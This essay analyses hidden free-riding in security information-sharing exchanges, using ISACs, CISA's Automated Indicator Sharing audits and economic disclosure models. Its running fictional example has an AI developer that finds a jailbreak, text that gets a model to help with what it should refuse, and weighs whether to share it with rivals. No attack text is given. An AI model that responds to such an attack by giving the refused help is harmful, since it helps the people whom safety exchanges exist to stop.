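# Sanitized, Trivial and Late Reports: Hidden Free-Riding in Safety Information Exchanges

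## What a safety exchange is and how a member can withhold inside one

A safety exchange is a standing arrangement in which organisations, often competitors, tell each other about dangers they find. Each submission is called a report. The hope is that a danger that harms one member will then do less harm to others. Banks use an exchange to warn each other of computer attacks. In March 2025, a group of large AI developers signed a voluntary agreement to share safety findings, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

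A member of a safety exchange can appear cooperative while withholding important information. It may read others' reports without sending any, send reports that nobody needs, remove the useful details from its reports, or hold back a finding until the others have learned it some other way. It might do these things to benefit from the exchange without contributing its share, but it might equally do them because its lawyer is nervous or its security team has only two people. These cases look much alike from outside.

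### How an exchange works

The clearest examples are information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector share security information. They date from a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set one up. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* describes them as typically nonprofits that infrastructure owners and operators founded, most with a round-the-clock warning service. The council now comprises 28 organisations. Exchanges can also be much looser. *Formal vs. Informal Sharing Groups*, from CI-ISAC, an Australian ISAC that spans all critical sectors, includes small Signal or WhatsApp groups among them. Governments run some exchanges too, such as the US Automated Indicator Sharing programme.

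Who may join depends on the exchange. In the financial sector, FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Regulators have no access to the channels, except for specifically authorised staff who need the information, for example to protect their own systems.

Much of what members send consists of indicators, which are machine-readable signs of an attack. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, give examples such as the internet address of a server that attackers use to control infected machines, the fingerprint of a harmful file, or the subject line of a malicious email. A firm can load these into its security tools and block whatever matches. An indicator on its own lacks context, which is information about why it matters and what to do about it. *Rethinking Information Sharing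 for Actionable Threat Intelligence* conjectures that context is often as important as the indicators. For example, an address with no explanation might belong to a criminal's server, or to a shared web host that many innocent sites also use.

A fuller report includes that context. Johnson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hostile state sends malicious emails to companies in a single industry. The companies use a shared forum to post the sender addresses, malware samples, an analysis of the exploit code, and the addresses of the attackers' servers. Company B posts a sample that it can only partly analyse. Company A analyses it further and posts what it learns, which protects all the companies, including B, better than B's own staff could have.

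A report to FS-ISAC goes through roughly these steps. A member submits it through the SHARE platform, by email or in a chat application. Software checks who sent it, extracts the indicators and compares them with other sources, and an analyst assesses the submission. FS-ISAC then publishes an alert to members and adds the indicators to a feed that members' security tools can read directly. A colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, limits how widely recipients may share the material. The alert names the member who submitted the report only if that member agrees.

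### Why shared findings invite free-riding

Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions while giving less than one could and had agreed to give. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and one member's choice hardly affects what the others do. Exchanges often come close to meeting all three conditions. A bank that writes up an attack spends its analysts' time and runs some risk that the details will leak, but the protection goes to other banks because the reporting bank already knows about the attack.

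Findings also do not get used up. If one bank blocks a malicious address, every other bank can still block it. Because an exchange can exclude outsiders, its pool of findings is what economists call a club good. But membership is usually enough to get access, and contributing is optional. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that some ISAC members consume more than they contribute and still keep their access to the benefits.

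The incentive to withhold is not overwhelming, because some members benefit from sharing some findings. Johnson and colleagues point out that firms gain expertise and trust by producing threat information, and company B in the scenario got a free malware analysis in return.

It can also reasonably be argued that free-riding does no harm. *Statistical Modelling of Information Sharing*, which models clubs that depend on their members for content, treats free-riders as harmless as long as extra copies cost nothing to supply. On this view, incentives help by raising the number of contributors, and chasing free-riders can even damage a club, since they may be a useful audience.

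Reading reports without contributing seems to do little direct harm to other members, although every additional reader is another place from which a finding could leak. Members lose more when findings are never shared. In another scenario from Johnson and colleagues, a retailer loses millions of card numbers and tells its customers, but doesn't disclose how the attackers got in. Within weeks the same methods work on several other retailers. The first retailer was not a free-rider, because it relied on its own defences and took nothing from anybody, but the damage to the others was the same as if it had been reading their reports for years. Reading without contributing also does indirect harm through what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "sucker effect", in which people hold back because they resent carrying others, sometimes even when contributing would have benefited them.

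### What a report is worth

So a measure of withholding has to look at what a member gives, relative to what it could have given, and that requires some notion of what a report is worth. For one recipient:

*value of a report = expected loss without the report − expected loss with it*

A recipient's expected loss is the harm it could suffer, multiplied by the probability of that harm, plus whatever it spends on responding. In a hypothetical example, a firm faces a 20% chance that an attack will succeed and cost it 300 units, so its expected loss is 60. A report lets the firm apply a fix that costs 5 and cuts the chance to 5%, which reduces its expected loss to 15 + 5 = 20. The report is therefore worth 40 to that firm. The report's value to the exchange is the sum of its values to all recipients.

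On this definition, the same document can be valuable to one member and worthless to another. A firm gains nothing from a report if it fixed the flaw last month or has nobody to apply the fix. Johnson and colleagues write that outside information has value only to the extent that an organisation "is equipped to act" on it. A report can also have negative value if a wrong indicator sends analysts on useless work or makes them feel safe when they are not. Because value is measured against what the recipient would have known anyway, a report loses value as recipients get closer to discovering the same thing themselves.

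The amount a member holds back is then its contribution shortfall:

*contribution shortfall = value of the member's in-scope findings, if shared promptly and in full − value of what the member delivered*

In-scope findings are what a member knows and is expected to share under the exchange's rules. A member's shortfall is the value of its in-scope findings minus the value of what it shares. Each value is calculated for the findings as a bundle, because two reports of one attack are worth barely more than one. A small firm that discovers nothing all year and sends nothing has a shortfall of zero, while a large firm that sends two hundred reports may have a very large shortfall if it withholds enough of what it knows.

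What counts as withholding depends heavily on an exchange's rules, which vary. FS-ISAC encourages members to submit reports but doesn't require it, so a silent bank breaks no rule, and it is debatable whether it has "agreed to give" anything. FS-ISAC also has a category for small US institutions that receive only critical notifications and take no part in the sharing platforms. Nobody expects reports from them, so they are not free-riders. CI-ISAC's *Operating Rules* (2026) require much more. Members "will frankly share" what they know within the exchange's cyber security purpose, "as quickly as operationally practicable", and a breach can end their membership. But the rules exempt sensitive elements, such as legally privileged, proprietary and detailed architectural information, so leaving a network diagram out of a report does not count as a shortfall.

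### Four ways to hold back one finding

Free-riding is open when a member visibly contributes nothing when the exchange expects it to, and hidden when the member still appears to meet expectations. One example, with fictional numbers, covers the main forms.

An AI developer finds an attack, a piece of text that gets a model to provide help it should refuse. The text also works on its rivals' models. If the developer shares the finding in full and at once, it is worth 100 units to those rivals combined.

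| What the developer sends | Name for it | Value delivered | Shortfall | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full report, at once | | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | Lurking | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| An attack that is already public | Trivial report | 2 | 98 | 1 |
| A summary without the attack text | Sanitized report | 15 | 85 | 1 |
| The full report, 45 days later | Late report | 10 | 90 | 1 |

Lurking means reading what other members share without contributing anything. It is open free-riding when the others can see who contributes, but it can go unnoticed when they cannot, for example because alerts are anonymous.

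A trivial report is one that is already known, irrelevant, or too slight to change what any recipient does. The public attack gets 2 units on the assumption that some rival had missed it. FS-ISAC has a rule for roughly this case. It does not count publicly available material as a member submission unless the member can tie it to events at its own firm.

A sanitized report is one from which someone has removed details, for good or bad reasons. Rivals who receive only the summary learn that a certain kind of attack exists and can start looking for it. But they cannot run the attack's text against their own models, so they miss most of what they needed to learn, which is whether they are exposed and whether a fix has worked.

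A late report arrives after losing much or all of its value. By day 45, most rivals have either found the attack themselves or suffered it. The late report matches the full report word for word, so a reviewer who graded only the text would give both full marks.

The table's last column is included because people have usually judged contributions by counting them. *Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) describes the prevailing approach as based on volume, with a free-rider defined as a member that does not contribute a quantity of data. In the example, a count of reports identifies the silent developer but rates the other four equally, although one of them delivered fifty times as much as another. A member can also combine forms of withholding. A summary without the attack text, sent on day 45, would be worth less than either 15 or 10 and would still count as one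 report.

### Poor reports and the intention behind them

The table does not show why the developer acted as it did. An exchange can often tell that a report is poor, but free-riding is only one possible explanation.

The simplest explanation for a member's silence is that it had nothing to report. Johnson and colleagues write that many organisations only consume indicators, and that those that produce them often have more advanced security capabilities. They also advise new members to watch how experienced members behave for a while, which looks the same as lurking from the outside.

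Lack of staff can produce nearly everything listed in the table. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that members may send raw events from their monitoring software to save the expense of cleaning the data and adding context. They call such low-quality contributions synonymous with free-riding, which goes too far. A company with money to spare might well send raw data to save effort, but so might two overworked analysts who have nothing else to send and no time to improve it. The analysts are not free-riding, because free-riding means giving less than one *could*.

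Executives and lawyers may also restrict what kinds of information a firm can release and in how much technical detail. Johnson and colleagues consider this appropriate where the concern is legitimate, but warn that arbitrary restrictions reduce the quality and timeliness of the information shared. The developer's bare summary might be all its lawyers would allow.

The hardest case is a member that withholds out of honest caution. The attack text is dangerous, and a leak would give it to the people the exchange is meant to stop. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) counts it as free-riding when members join but share too little because of perceived risks like this one. But a member that sincerely expects a report to do more harm than good is not trying to get something for nothing. Fear of leaks is also the first excuse a real free-rider would give. Motives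 may well be mixed within a single company, with a security engineer who worries about leaks and a commercial director who is quietly pleased to see a competitor left exposed.

How far a poor report should raise suspicion depends on how often honest members send the same thing. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that an exchange has 50 members, each with one serious finding, and that 10 of them are free-riders. Nine of the free-riders send a bare summary, and so do 18 of the 40 honest members, on legal advice or out of fear. The exchange receives 27 bare summaries, 9 of them from free-riders, so a bare summary raises the chance that its sender is free-riding from 20% to 33%. If only 2 honest members had sent bare summaries, the chance would be 82%.

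## Why a member can withhold without being found out

Sending a poor report is risky only if the other members might notice and would do something about it. In many exchanges neither is likely, so a purely self-interested member can send whichever report is least burdensome.

### When a token report pays

A full report takes staff time to write. It also creates legal exposure, because it may show that the sender suffered a breach or sold a flawed product, and it may give rivals information that the sender could have kept as an advantage. The exchange itself can also leak what it receives. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. The firm claimed that CERT had given third parties, including potential competitors,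 details of vulnerabilities the firm had reported.

Companies may overestimate how much sharing weakens their competitive position. Daniel (2025), in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, argues that a company's edge comes mainly from its analysis and actions rather than raw data, though he accepts that sharing takes resources away from other work. He heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, and his article invites readers to join, so he has a reason to take this view. His argument seems right for lists of malicious addresses, which rival vendors collect anyway, but is less convincing for a finding that took one company months of research.

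A token report avoids most of these costs. It may be trivial, sanitized or late, and a member sends it mainly so as to have sent something. A self-interested member prefers it to a full report when:

*cost saved by the token report > chance of detection × loss if caught*

The AI developer from the earlier example has found an attack that also works on its rivals' models. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a full report would cost it 30 units: 8 in staff time, 10 in legal exposure and 12 in lost advantage. A token report costs 2, so it saves 28. If the exchange detects token reports 10% of the time, and a member loses 100 units in reputation and access when that happens, the expected loss is 10, so the developer sends the token report. The chance of detection would have to exceed 28% before the full report became the better choice. An exchange might raise that chance, for example by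 auditing members, but many have no such checks. Where the rules only encourage reports, as at FS-ISAC, the expected loss may be close to zero, and then almost any saving is enough to make a token report the better choice.

Some members will still share in full. If a rival would respond to the full report with a fix worth 25 units to the developer, the developer's net loss from sharing falls from 30 units to 5, which is less than the 12 it loses with the token report once the risk is included.

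Using the same numbers, suppose that an exchange starts counting reports and that this raises the chance of other members noticing a silent member from 10% to 90%.

| What the developer does | Direct cost | Total expected cost, no counting | Total expected cost, with counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the full report | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Sends a token report | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Sends nothing | 0 | 10 | 90 |

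Once the exchange starts counting reports, the developer, which had sent none, sends a token one. Counting penalizes silence but gives the developer no more reason to send a full report instead of a token one, so the number of reports rises while its rivals remain almost as exposed as before.

### How sharing changes what firms spend

The developer's costs are fixed in the example, but in practice what one member shares affects how much the others spend on finding dangers themselves. This can give a firm a reason to withhold even when sharing is free and the recipient is not a competitor.

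Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this with two firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. Each also shares a portion of what its spending produces, and that portion protects the other firm. In the simplest version, a unit of security received from the other firm gives a firm exactly the same protection as a unit it buys itself.

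Suppose each firm would spend 10 units alone, and an enforceable agreement makes each share half. Each firm then cuts its spending by whatever it receives. If both spend *x*, then *x* = 10 − *x*/2, so *x* is about 6.7. Both firms are as secure as before and spend two-thirds as much.

If firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. Half of that reaches firm 1, which now needs to spend only 5. Breaking the agreement saves firm 1 a further 1.7 units, because firm 2 spends more when it receives nothing and so has more to share. Firm 2 now spends 10 whether it shares or not, so the slightest cost of sharing would make it stop too, and both firms would be back at 10. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms free to choose how much they share will share nothing. They deliberately left out competition, which would add to the problem, by assuming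 that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach.

Receiving shared information can make a firm less secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives it cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses.

They propose charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, and paying it a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be if everyone behaved ideally. A member that withholds then pays for the damage it causes. But the exchange would have to verify every member's losses and know how spending changes each member's risk, which no exchange is likely to know.

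Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey as evidence that firms hold back. About 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. The survey is weak support because ISACs were only a few years old, and a company that had never joined one could not free-ride on it.

The result assumes that shared information reduces, or at least doesn't increase, the benefit of a firm's own spending. That fits a list of malicious addresses, which replaces work the recipient would otherwise have done. It fits less well when a report reveals a kind of danger that recipients had never considered, since they may then spend more on looking for it. This case doesn't seem far-fetched for a new technology, though Gordon and colleagues call it unrealistic. If it holds, their algebra gives the opposite result, because sharing makes the partner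 spend more and the sharer gains from some of the extra security.

Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing and spending can reinforce each other, but for a different reason. In their model, two firms with competing products first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing hurts the firm that does it, because the information may leak and frighten its customers, but it helps the rival, whose customers feel safer knowing the two firms cooperate. The rival then faces stronger demand and raises its prices, which lets the sharer charge more too.

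In this model, more sharing or spending by one firm leads the other to do more of both. Firms whose products are close substitutes share more, since they have the most to gain from weaker price competition. Larger firms also share more. No firm shares everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks outweighs the benefits as a firm approaches full disclosure. If cooperation reduced the rival's demand instead of raising it, neither firm would share anything.

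This is a reason for optimism about exchanges between competitors, but probably not about hidden free-riding. The mechanism works only if customers respond to how much each firm shares. Customers of a bank or an AI developer can at best see that it belongs to an exchange. A member that sends token reports looks the same to them as one that shares in full, so the incentive to share in full disappears.

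The effect of competition also varies with the kind of information. In an earlier paper, *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985), Gal-Or studied firms that each have private information about demand in their market. She found that the only equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own, was to share none of it. Gordon and colleagues note that results in this literature are very sensitive to such assumptions, including whether firms compete on price or quantity. So we can't infer from theory alone whether rivals will share.

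A sharing programme may also survive free-riding. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes a simulation of the decisions that managers and security staff make in such a programme. Free-riding made sharing more volatile and less useful early on, but cost savings and a belief that the information was useful were likely to bring success later. This is evidence about what could happen under certain decision rules, which real managers may or may not follow.

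### Whether rivals tell each other the truth

In the models so far, a firm decides how much to share, but whatever it shares is assumed to be true. Gordon and colleagues point out that most research on trade associations makes the same assumption, and they describe an exception, Ziv's 1993 model. In it, firms in an association report their production costs to each other and then decide how much to produce. A firm that appears to have low costs can expect its rivals to leave it more of the market. Every firm therefore has a reason to understate its costs, so honesty is not an equilibrium, even though all of them might benefit from an honest exchange.

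Ziv's solution is a fee that rises as the reported cost falls, so a firm has to pay to claim that it is efficient. The association can give the money to the other members. For some values of the model's parameters, sharing is still worthwhile after the fees.

A member of a safety exchange can easily say that it tested its product and found nothing serious. Rivals can't check this without access to the member's test records.

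Yet competitors do sometimes exchange honest ideas, and an economic model of conversations among competitors offers an explanation. Two rivals take turns to speak. When one describes an idea honestly, the other has a probability *p* of thinking of the next idea, which it can then pass back. Each new idea is worth a fraction *b* of the one before. The two compete for a fraction *θ* of their customers. A speaker that goes quiet stays one idea ahead and earns more from the contested customers, but it also ends the conversation and loses whatever would have come back. Honesty pays when:

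*p × b ≥ θ*

If the listener has a 50% chance of improving on each idea, and each idea is worth 95% of the last, the left-hand side is 0.475, so the rivals will talk honestly as long as they compete for less than 47.5% of their customers. This result depends on the listener needing to hear one idea to think of the next. Otherwise, the speaker loses nothing by misleading its rival, who discovers the deception only after the conversation is over.

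The model fits the earlier malware scenario, in which company A extended company B's partial analysis, but not a finding that is already complete. An AI developer that has both the attack and a working fix needs nothing from its rivals, so it has less reason to share them. If the model is right, members should share unsolved problems more readily than solved ones.

The model also predicts that the best ideas are shared least widely. If one of the two rivals tells a third company after they finish talking, it gives away everything the conversation produced in the hope of getting one improvement back. With the same *p* and *b*, and competition for 10% of customers, it shares an idea that has gone through up to six steps and withholds one that has gone through seven or more. Reporting a finding to an exchange that sends every report to all its members means giving it away in the same way, so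 members may prefer to keep their most developed ones for a few partners who can add to them.

### Why silence should give a member away

If members don't volunteer what they know, the others might still infer it from their silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the number, but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a seller who says nothing has no apples. Buyers always assume the worst that fits what the seller said, so the seller's best policy is to reveal the true number.

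The equivalent in a safety exchange would be a rule that members report serious findings, combined with common knowledge that every member has a serious finding each quarter. A quarter without a report would then prove that the member was withholding. Any member that cared about its standing would report, and the exchange would need no investigators.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman and a sceptical buyer, on the explicit condition that the buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back. Disclosure must also be free. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives an example where it isn't. If labelling a box costs as much as 10 apples are worth, and every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, sellers with fewer than 20 apples leave the box unlabelled. Buyers understand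 this and pay for 10 apples, the average in an unlabelled box. Reporting to an exchange isn't free either, so some members would stay silent even if everybody knew that they had findings.

A more serious difficulty is that the other members usually don't know whether a member has found anything. Milgrom mentioned this possibility but didn't explore it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took it up while trying to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. In Smith's account, some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

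Suppose that 70% of the apple sellers have never looked inside their boxes. An unlabelled box now most likely comes from one of these sellers, whose boxes hold 50 apples on average. By Smith's formula, buyers will pay for about 46 apples when they see no label. Every seller who has looked and counted fewer than 46 therefore does better by saying nothing.

These models probably overstate how much people hide. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits. Similar motives presumably keep some members of safety exchanges honest, but they are weaker where nobody outside the company will learn that there was something to disclose.

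### What silence reveals about a member

The same reasoning gives a formula for an exchange. Let *q* be the probability that a member has a serious finding in a given period, and *w* the share of findings that members withhold. Then:

*chance that a silent member holds a finding = qw / (qw + 1 − q)*

Suppose that *q* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.5. Out of 1,000 members, 300 have a finding and 150 of those withhold it, while 700 have nothing to report. Of the 850 silent members, 150, or about 18%, are withholding a finding. The exchange learns very little from the silence, because it could have calculated before the period began that 15% of all members would withhold one. It could not reasonably accuse a silent member when the probability of withholding is only about 18%.

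The chance that a silent member is withholding a finding depends heavily on *q*. It rises to 82% if 90% of members have a finding in each period and again withhold half. It reaches 100% if every member always has a finding, which is Grossman's case.

A long silence is stronger evidence of withholding than a short one. When *q* is 0.3, an honest member is silent in any one quarter with probability 0.7, and in eight consecutive quarters with probability 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. In an exchange with 40 honest members and 10 that withhold everything, about two of the honest members will have sent nothing after eight quarters, along with all ten withholders. A member that has been silent for all eight quarters is therefore withholding with a probability of about 80%.

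This calculation needs a good estimate of *q* for each member. A small firm that makes a serious finding in only 10% of quarters has a 43% chance of honestly having nothing serious to report for eight quarters in a row, so its silence is weak evidence of withholding. Findings may also cluster, for example around product launches, which would make long gaps more common than the formula implies. A suspected member can always say that it doesn't look very hard, and the exchange will struggle to disprove this without independent evidence of what the member knew.

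### How a trivial report destroys the signal

Even if it knows *q* exactly, the exchange can make these inferences only if withholding members stay silent. Suppose it now requires every member to report each quarter. In the exchange with 50 members, about 15 have a serious finding in a typical quarter. Of these, 12 are honest and send it, and the other 3 send something trivial instead. The 35 members that have found nothing serious, 28 of them honest, also send something trivial because they have to report. Of the 50 reports the exchange receives, 38 are trivial, and 3 of those conceal a finding.

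The odds for any one trivial report are the same as for silence, about 8% in this case. Silence is easy to see, but to detect triviality somebody has to read all 50 reports and judge whether each one contained anything new to its recipients. If nobody does, the exchange has lost a weak signal that took no effort to collect and gained 38 reports to read.

A quota also makes it easier for a member with several findings to withhold some unnoticed. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only a few facts about a product, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and leaves out the rest. A member that must submit one report a quarter can similarly choose the finding it loses least by sharing. Other members have no particular reason to ask what else it found, since it sent what the rules required.

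The quota does the most damage to detection over several quarters. Without it, only about 12 members would have sent nothing for eight quarters, and 10 of them would have been withholders. Because of the quota, every member has sent eight reports, so counting reports no longer distinguishes the 10 withholders from the other 40.

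## Members who only read and members who send volume without value

Exchanges seldom publish who contributes what, so the evidence on lurking is thin. The best evidence comes from a survey of one Swiss ISAC and a series of audits of a US government programme. In both, most members send little, but there is not much sign that they do so to exploit the others.

### What members of a Swiss exchange say they share

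*To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the 424 members of MELANI-net, Switzerland's national ISAC, in late 2017, and 262 of them (62%) answered the anonymous questionnaire. The members are senior managers in charge of cybersecurity at public bodies or companies that run critical infrastructure. No law obliges them to share anything. A member posts information about a threat on an internal message board, others comment, and those who want to go into detail meet in person.

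The questionnaire measured the frequency of sharing and what Mermoud and colleagues call its intensity. For frequency, members rated five statements, such as "I frequently share my information security knowledge with MELANI", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For intensity, they estimated how often they comment on what others have posted, from 1 (never) to 7 (every time).

The typical member approves of sharing but doesn't do much of it. Sharing frequency averaged 2.68, a little below neutral. Intensity averaged 2.34, between "rarely" (less than 10% of the chances a member had) and "occasionally" (about 30%). Yet the same people gave an average of 4.10 out of 5 to statements that sharing is useful and reduces risk.

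Few members of this exchange seem to share nothing at all. Of the 237 members whose answers went into one of the statistical models, only 12 had the lowest possible score for sharing frequency, and one had the highest. Even those 12 may share sometimes, since they had only disagreed strongly that they share *frequently*. Lurking in this exchange therefore looks more like a matter of degree than the habit of a distinct group.

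Mermoud and colleagues then tested which attitudes went with more sharing.

| Members scored higher if they ... | Frequency of sharing | Commenting on others' posts |
|---|---|---|
| expected help from others in return | yes | yes |
| found sharing less laborious | yes | yes |
| trusted their colleagues' knowledge | yes | no clear link |
| expected money or job security in return | yes | no clear link |
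| thought sharing useful | no clear link | yes |
| expected a better reputation | no clear link | no clear link |

The result for effort gives some support to the innocent explanation of lurking, that busy people don't get round to sharing. But someone who shares little for selfish reasons might also say that sharing takes too much time. The result for reputation is awkward for exchanges that hope to discipline members through their reputation among other members. Mermoud and colleagues suspect that their reputation scale, which researchers developed for public forums, doesn't suit a closed group that handles classified material. Its questions were also about gaining a reputation for sharing, and members might care much more about losing one.

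These are correlations in one exchange at one time, and members reported their own behaviour. The true level of sharing is probably lower than the reported averages, because managers who ignore a questionnaire endorsed by their ISAC may well ignore its message board too. The survey also didn't measure the value of the contributions.

Mermoud and colleagues advise against compulsory sharing, partly because people may follow the letter of the rule by sending "irrelevant, non-timely, or false information". This matches the earlier argument about quotas, but their survey can't test it because MELANI-net has no such rule.

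### The case for letting members only read

Lurking is far more common in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since March 2016. AIS passes indicators automatically and free of charge between federal agencies, companies, state governments, ISACs and some foreign partners. Only 2 of its 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018, according to *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a report by the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department.

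In January 2016 the White House urged federal agencies to use AIS to share indicators from incidents on their own networks, but this made little difference. AIS had 33 federal participants in 2018, so at least 24 of them sent nothing, even if all nine contributors were federal.

These counts may miss some contributors, because members can also send indicators through an ISAC or a commercial product that connects to AIS (DHS OIG, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act*, 2022). But it seems unlikely that most of the other 243 participants contribute this way.

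Members who only read cost almost nothing to serve, and there is another good argument in their defence. The US government pays for AIS to make the country's networks safer, so for the government, a company that blocks an attack because of an AIS indicator is a success even if it never reports anything itself.

Many of the silent members also have little to give. DHS OIG reported in 2022 that smaller agencies and companies lacked the staff to share indicators. They could email a written report, but converting it to the format AIS requires was too hard. Some federal bodies told CISA they were not mature enough to produce unique indicators of value to others, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). If that is true, their contribution shortfall is close to zero, and pressing them to report would mostly produce trivial reports.

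This defence doesn't cover other federal bodies that were reluctant to spend resources on preparing what they knew for outsiders. Their reluctance is the closest thing in the audits to an admission of free-riding, since they apparently had information and could have shared it. Members who only read are also less protected themselves when few members contribute. In its 2020 audit, DHS OIG called the small number of contributors the main obstacle to better and more useful information.

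### How one participant made the programme grow tenfold

AIS has distributed a great many indicators despite having so few contributors. The yearly figures in DHS OIG's 2025 audit also count some defensive measures, such as signatures for detecting an attack.

| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
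| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.05 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

AIS volume collapsed in 2022 and had almost fully recovered by 2024, but the number of participants had halved a year before the collapse and barely rose during the recovery.

Two participants account for most of the swings in volume. Volume fell in 2022 when a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. Without those 9 million, the 2021 total would have been about 0.9 million, close to what AIS shared in 2022. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, which covers a 2024 audit.

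The recovery came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024. That year it supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection, which is open to all participants, and 83% of those in the federal collection, which is open only to federal agencies.

According to the audit, the public collection held 4.96 million indicators in 2024 and the federal one held 5.32 million. The platform's share comes to about 4.4 million of each, so CISA very probably counted the same 4.4 million indicators twice, once in each collection. The 10.3 million total may therefore include only about 5.3 million different indicators.

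Without the platform, the public collection would have grown by about 6%, from 514,000 indicators in 2023 to about 545,000. The rest of the federal collection grew more, from about 525,000 to roughly 900,000. The platform accounts for about 95% of the overall increase that made 2024 look like a recovery.

Measuring efficiency by volume would be just as misleading. CISA says AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to run. If it cost that much in both years, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 in 2023 to just over $1 in 2024, almost entirely because one participant joined.

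The platform's 4.4 million indicators may still reflect what many companies saw, because it passes on indicators from its own customers. If so, the number of participants is also a poor measure of breadth, since one participant can represent hundreds of firms or a single small agency.

The platform's share of the volume doesn't show how much AIS would lose if the platform left. That depends on how many of its indicators recipients already get from commercial feeds or other sources. DHS OIG didn't measure this overlap, but it did warn that relying so heavily on a few participants leaves the programme exposed if they leave, as the federal agency had done.

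*Helping Hands*, a 2022 paper by Bouwman and colleagues, studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members. It found that the coalition's list of malicious web domains mostly collected what industry sources had already published. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58% of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25% of those related to the pandemic, which the group was set up to address. The volunteers therefore added most in their speciality, but pandemic-related domains made up at most a tenth of the list.

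The coalition's quality check contributed to this. It kept false alarms low by testing submissions against an existing service that combines the verdicts of many security products, but a domain that nobody else had noticed yet was likely to fail.

### What the recipients received

Even the totals for AIS are uncertain. CISA told DHS OIG auditors that the number of indicators had risen by more than 162% between 2019 and 2020, but the auditors could not validate this. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor to run a query. In 2018, CISA had shut down the dashboard that produced such reports because it lacked staff. The auditors tried to trace the numbers to their source but received contradictory and incomplete documents, and officials said they could not confirm from the system how many distinct indicators it had shared.

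DHS OIG recommended a formal process for verifying the count. CISA responded that the new version of AIS would score each indicator based on whether other sources corroborate it. The auditors rightly rejected this response because it didn't address how to verify the count, though such a score probably matters more to recipients than an accurate total.

Users mainly complained about missing context. For the 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the quality of the information they received. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do, and six said they had to add information from other sources. Five called the programme effective or helpful. Some of those who complained about quality still found the information beneficial.

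Two years later, three federal and five non-federal bodies told the auditors that most indicators still didn't contain enough context to act on. Users also described false positives, including indicators for addresses that turned out to be known and harmless. Some participants had shared unconfirmed malware indicators, which set off alarms in other members' security tools. The inspector general for the US intelligence agencies separately found that much of the information didn't include the reason an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant.

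Indicators like these can have negative value, for example when a company blocks a harmless address and loses the business it did through that address. Many such indicators together can also hide a useful one.

AIS still has some value. The non-federal participants interviewed for the 2025 audit told DHS OIG that they found it useful and effective. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combined findings from the inspectors general of seven US departments and agencies, concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024.

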